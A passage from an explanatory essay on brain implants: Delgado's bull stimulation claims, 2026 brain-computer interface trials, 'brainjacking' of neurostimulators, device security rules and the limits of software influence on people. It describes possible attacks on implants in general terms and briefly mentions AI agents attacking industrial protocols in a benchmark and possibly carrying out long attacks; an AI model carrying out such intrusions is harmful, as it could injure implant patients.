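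Delgado believed he had switched off the bulls' aggression. Marzullo thinks the stimulation probably interrupted their movement instead, because the stimulated areas help plan and control movement. A person whose arm stops halfway through a punch may be just as angry as before. Heart rate or blood pressure might have helped distinguish the two explanations, but Delgado reported neither. Nobody seems to have examined the bulls' brains to confirm where the electrodes were.

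Some evidence favours Delgado. In a 1970 book, he wrote that after repeated stimulation the bulls tolerated people in the ring for several minutes, which a brief block on movement would not explain. But tiredness could explain it, and he published no systematic scores of the bulls' behaviour. When he stimulated docile bulls to try to make them aggressive, they moved but did not attack. He also admitted that the effect varied from bull to bull.

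The neuropsychologist Peter Snyder is harsher. According to the Stimulating Brains podcast page *Peter Snyder about Jose Delgado remote controlling the brain*, he and others uncovered a "quite spectacular deceit" in what Delgado told journalists about the bull. Snyder's father worked with Delgado and took over his Yale laboratory, so Snyder had unusually good access to people who knew the work, though his view of it may not be neutral. Marzullo's reading doesn't require deceit. On the published evidence, the electrodes stopped the bull, but the claim that they made it peaceful remains unproven.

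Delgado told bullfighters who feared cheating that implanting a bull took too many experts, that nobody could hide the equipment on its head, and that the results were too variable. These obstacles are also relevant to secret mind control. Modern implants fit under the skin, which removes the second obstacle, but the first still applies because nobody can put electrodes in a brain over the internet.

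### Brain-computer interface trials in 2026

A brain-computer interface translates brain activity into commands for a machine. In January 2026, Neuralink said that 21 people had joined its trials, two years after its first human implant. Participants have used the device to control cursors, play games and operate robotic arms. Synchron, which threads its electrodes through a blood vessel instead of opening the skull, had implanted its device in ten people and was preparing a larger trial. American regulators had allowed a third company, Paradromics, to start testing an implant for people who cannot speak.

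These trials mainly test devices that read brain activity, though Neuralink also plans an implant that would stimulate the visual cortex in blind people. Probably no more than a few hundred people have experimental interfaces, including those in academic studies and Chinese trials, while well over 100,000 have deep brain stimulators. The older devices therefore matter much more for the risk of harmful stimulation.

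Trials create risks of their own. *Mind the gap* (2025), a paper on the oversight of this research, says most of the ethics boards that approve trials have no cybersecurity experts and so may overlook the danger of hacking. It lists the theft of private information and interference with behaviour as concerns. A trial could reduce both risks fairly cheaply by having a security engineer review the device before surgery.

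The first concern is easy to exaggerate. *Mind the gap* says it may be possible to extract a person's PIN from brain signals recorded on the scalp. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2012, researchers showed volunteers a series of numbers and looked for signs of recognition. They could guess private information somewhat better than chance, but could not read it directly. Implanted electrodes record far more detail, and programs can now turn a trial participant's attempted speech into text, though the participant usually has to train the system first. The privacy risk is therefore likely to grow.

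### Could someone hijack a neurostimulator?

Pycroft and colleagues, several of them neurosurgeons at Oxford, define brainjacking as unauthorised control of a brain implant. They call the risk "small but real". If an attacker switched off a stimulator, the patient's symptoms could return, in some conditions more severely. Other attacks could worsen the patient's movement, cause pain, alter emotions or impulse control, damage brain tissue, or disable the implant so that a surgeon had to replace it. The device may also hold private information such as the patient's name and diagnosis.

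An attacker's options would depend on where the electrodes already were. An implant for tremor cannot make the patient hear voices or walk to a particular place. Most of the documented effects on mood and behaviour come from case reports in which an electrode affected the wrong area, so doctors know these effects are possible but cannot reliably produce a specific one. Pycroft and colleagues describe some of their own scenarios as highly speculative.

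They are most concerned about a scenario resembling the steered rats, in which an attacker who controlled an electrode in a reward area might reinforce harmful behaviour over time. Few patients have electrodes there, and the attacker would need to control the device for a long time while also watching what the patient did. Nobody has shown this in a person. Of the attacks described in the literature on implant security, it comes closest to real control of a human being, but it is also one of the hardest to carry out.

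Several features make any attack difficult. Older stimulators communicate only over a few centimetres, the software normally blocks dangerous settings, and a patient whose device stops can usually switch it on again. But newer devices use common wireless standards such as Bluetooth, and manufacturers have considered letting doctors adjust implants over the internet. This would spare patients long journeys to a clinic, but it might also let an intruder in another country reach the implant.

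Security is harder to add to an implant than to a laptop. Many stimulators run on non-rechargeable batteries that last from less than a year to a decade, and extra computation drains them faster, so the patient needs replacement surgery sooner. Doctors must also be able to reach the settings in an emergency, even if the patient is unconscious and far from home. Pycroft and colleagues discuss encryption, records of every access, checks that whoever changes the settings is near the patient, and a wearable device that screens wireless messages. They also warn against relying on a secret design for protection. Similarly, the unfamiliar protocols in PLCBench only delayed the best AI agents. That result is a good reason to test implants, but it is not evidence that an AI could take one over.

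A newer kind of stimulator adjusts itself by measuring the patient's brain signals. Such a device might be safer because people would need to change its settings less often, but false measurements could make it respond wrongly. Pycroft and colleagues compare some experimental versions to a SCADA system and mention Stuxnet as a precedent. The comparison fits the device's design but not the scale of the damage, because one implant affects one person, and a widespread attack would need a flaw that many implants shared and a way to reach them all.

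### Warnings, rules and the missing victims

By 2016, security researchers had publicly taken control of insulin pumps and implanted defibrillators in ways that could have killed a patient. American authorities had responded by warning about weak security and fixed passwords in medical devices. Dick Cheney reportedly had his defibrillator's wireless function disabled while he was vice president, for fear of assassination.

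In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers with a security flaw, and said it knew of no patients harmed by the flaw. In 2018 a US government advisory described a flaw in a portable programmer that clinicians use with some Medtronic neurostimulators and drug pumps. The programmer stored patients' information unencrypted on a removable card. Someone with physical access could read that information, but the flaw did not let them control the implants.

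Since March 2023, American law has required companies seeking approval for a new medical device that contains software and can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and a list of the software components. European rules also require manufacturers to protect devices against unauthorised access. These requirements mainly help future patients. A person who received a stimulator in 2020 may keep it into the 2030s, and the company can fix a flaw only if the implant accepts updates.

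There appears to be no public record of anyone attacking a patient through a neurostimulator. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (2018), an ethics paper that Pycroft co-wrote, called such an attack "currently hypothetical" as far as its authors knew. IT-Online quotes a Kaspersky researcher as saying that nobody had observed one outside research. Kaspersky sells protection against hackers, so it had little reason to play down the threat. Both statements predate AI agents that can carry out long attacks.

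The 2018 paper also refers to "documented attacks" on insulin pumps and pacemakers, but the cases that Pycroft and colleagues described two years earlier were demonstrations by researchers. They also mention a murder involving an insulin pump that the killer had not hacked.

The lack of recorded attacks is some evidence that attacks are rare, but it is weaker than it seems because doctors may not recognise every attack. Suppose 100,000 patients used these implants for ten years, a total of a million patient-years, and nobody recorded an attack. If doctors recognised every attack, the true rate would probably be below three per million patient-years, since a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing none. If they recognised only one in ten, the true rate could be as high as thirty. Pycroft and colleagues say implants fail fairly often and doctors rarely examine them for the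 cause, so doctors could plausibly miss most attacks.

### Which kinds of influence are possible

Software has affected human nervous systems in limited ways. Images on a screen have caused seizures, and transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) coils have made muscles twitch. Programs have used electrodes to relieve tremor, make people feel touch or see spots of light, and move a paralysed hand. All of these except the images require special equipment on, in or around the person's body.

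An intruder could conceivably use an implant that can stimulate to cause pain, bring back symptoms or disturb a patient's mood. Slowly training someone through rewards is also conceivable, but much less likely. In each case, where the surgeon placed the electrodes limits what the intruder can do. The influence ends when the device stops working or the intruder loses access, though any injury or learned habit may remain.

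No known device could create a simulated world like the one in *The Matrix*. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, while each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the device would also have to supply hearing, touch and balance. More electrodes might narrow this gap, but they would still have to be inside the person's head. No known mechanism would let software use a power cable or a phone signal to impose a chosen movement or thought on someone who has no implant and isn't in contact with a stimulating machine. Software could only show or tell them something, which they might not act on.
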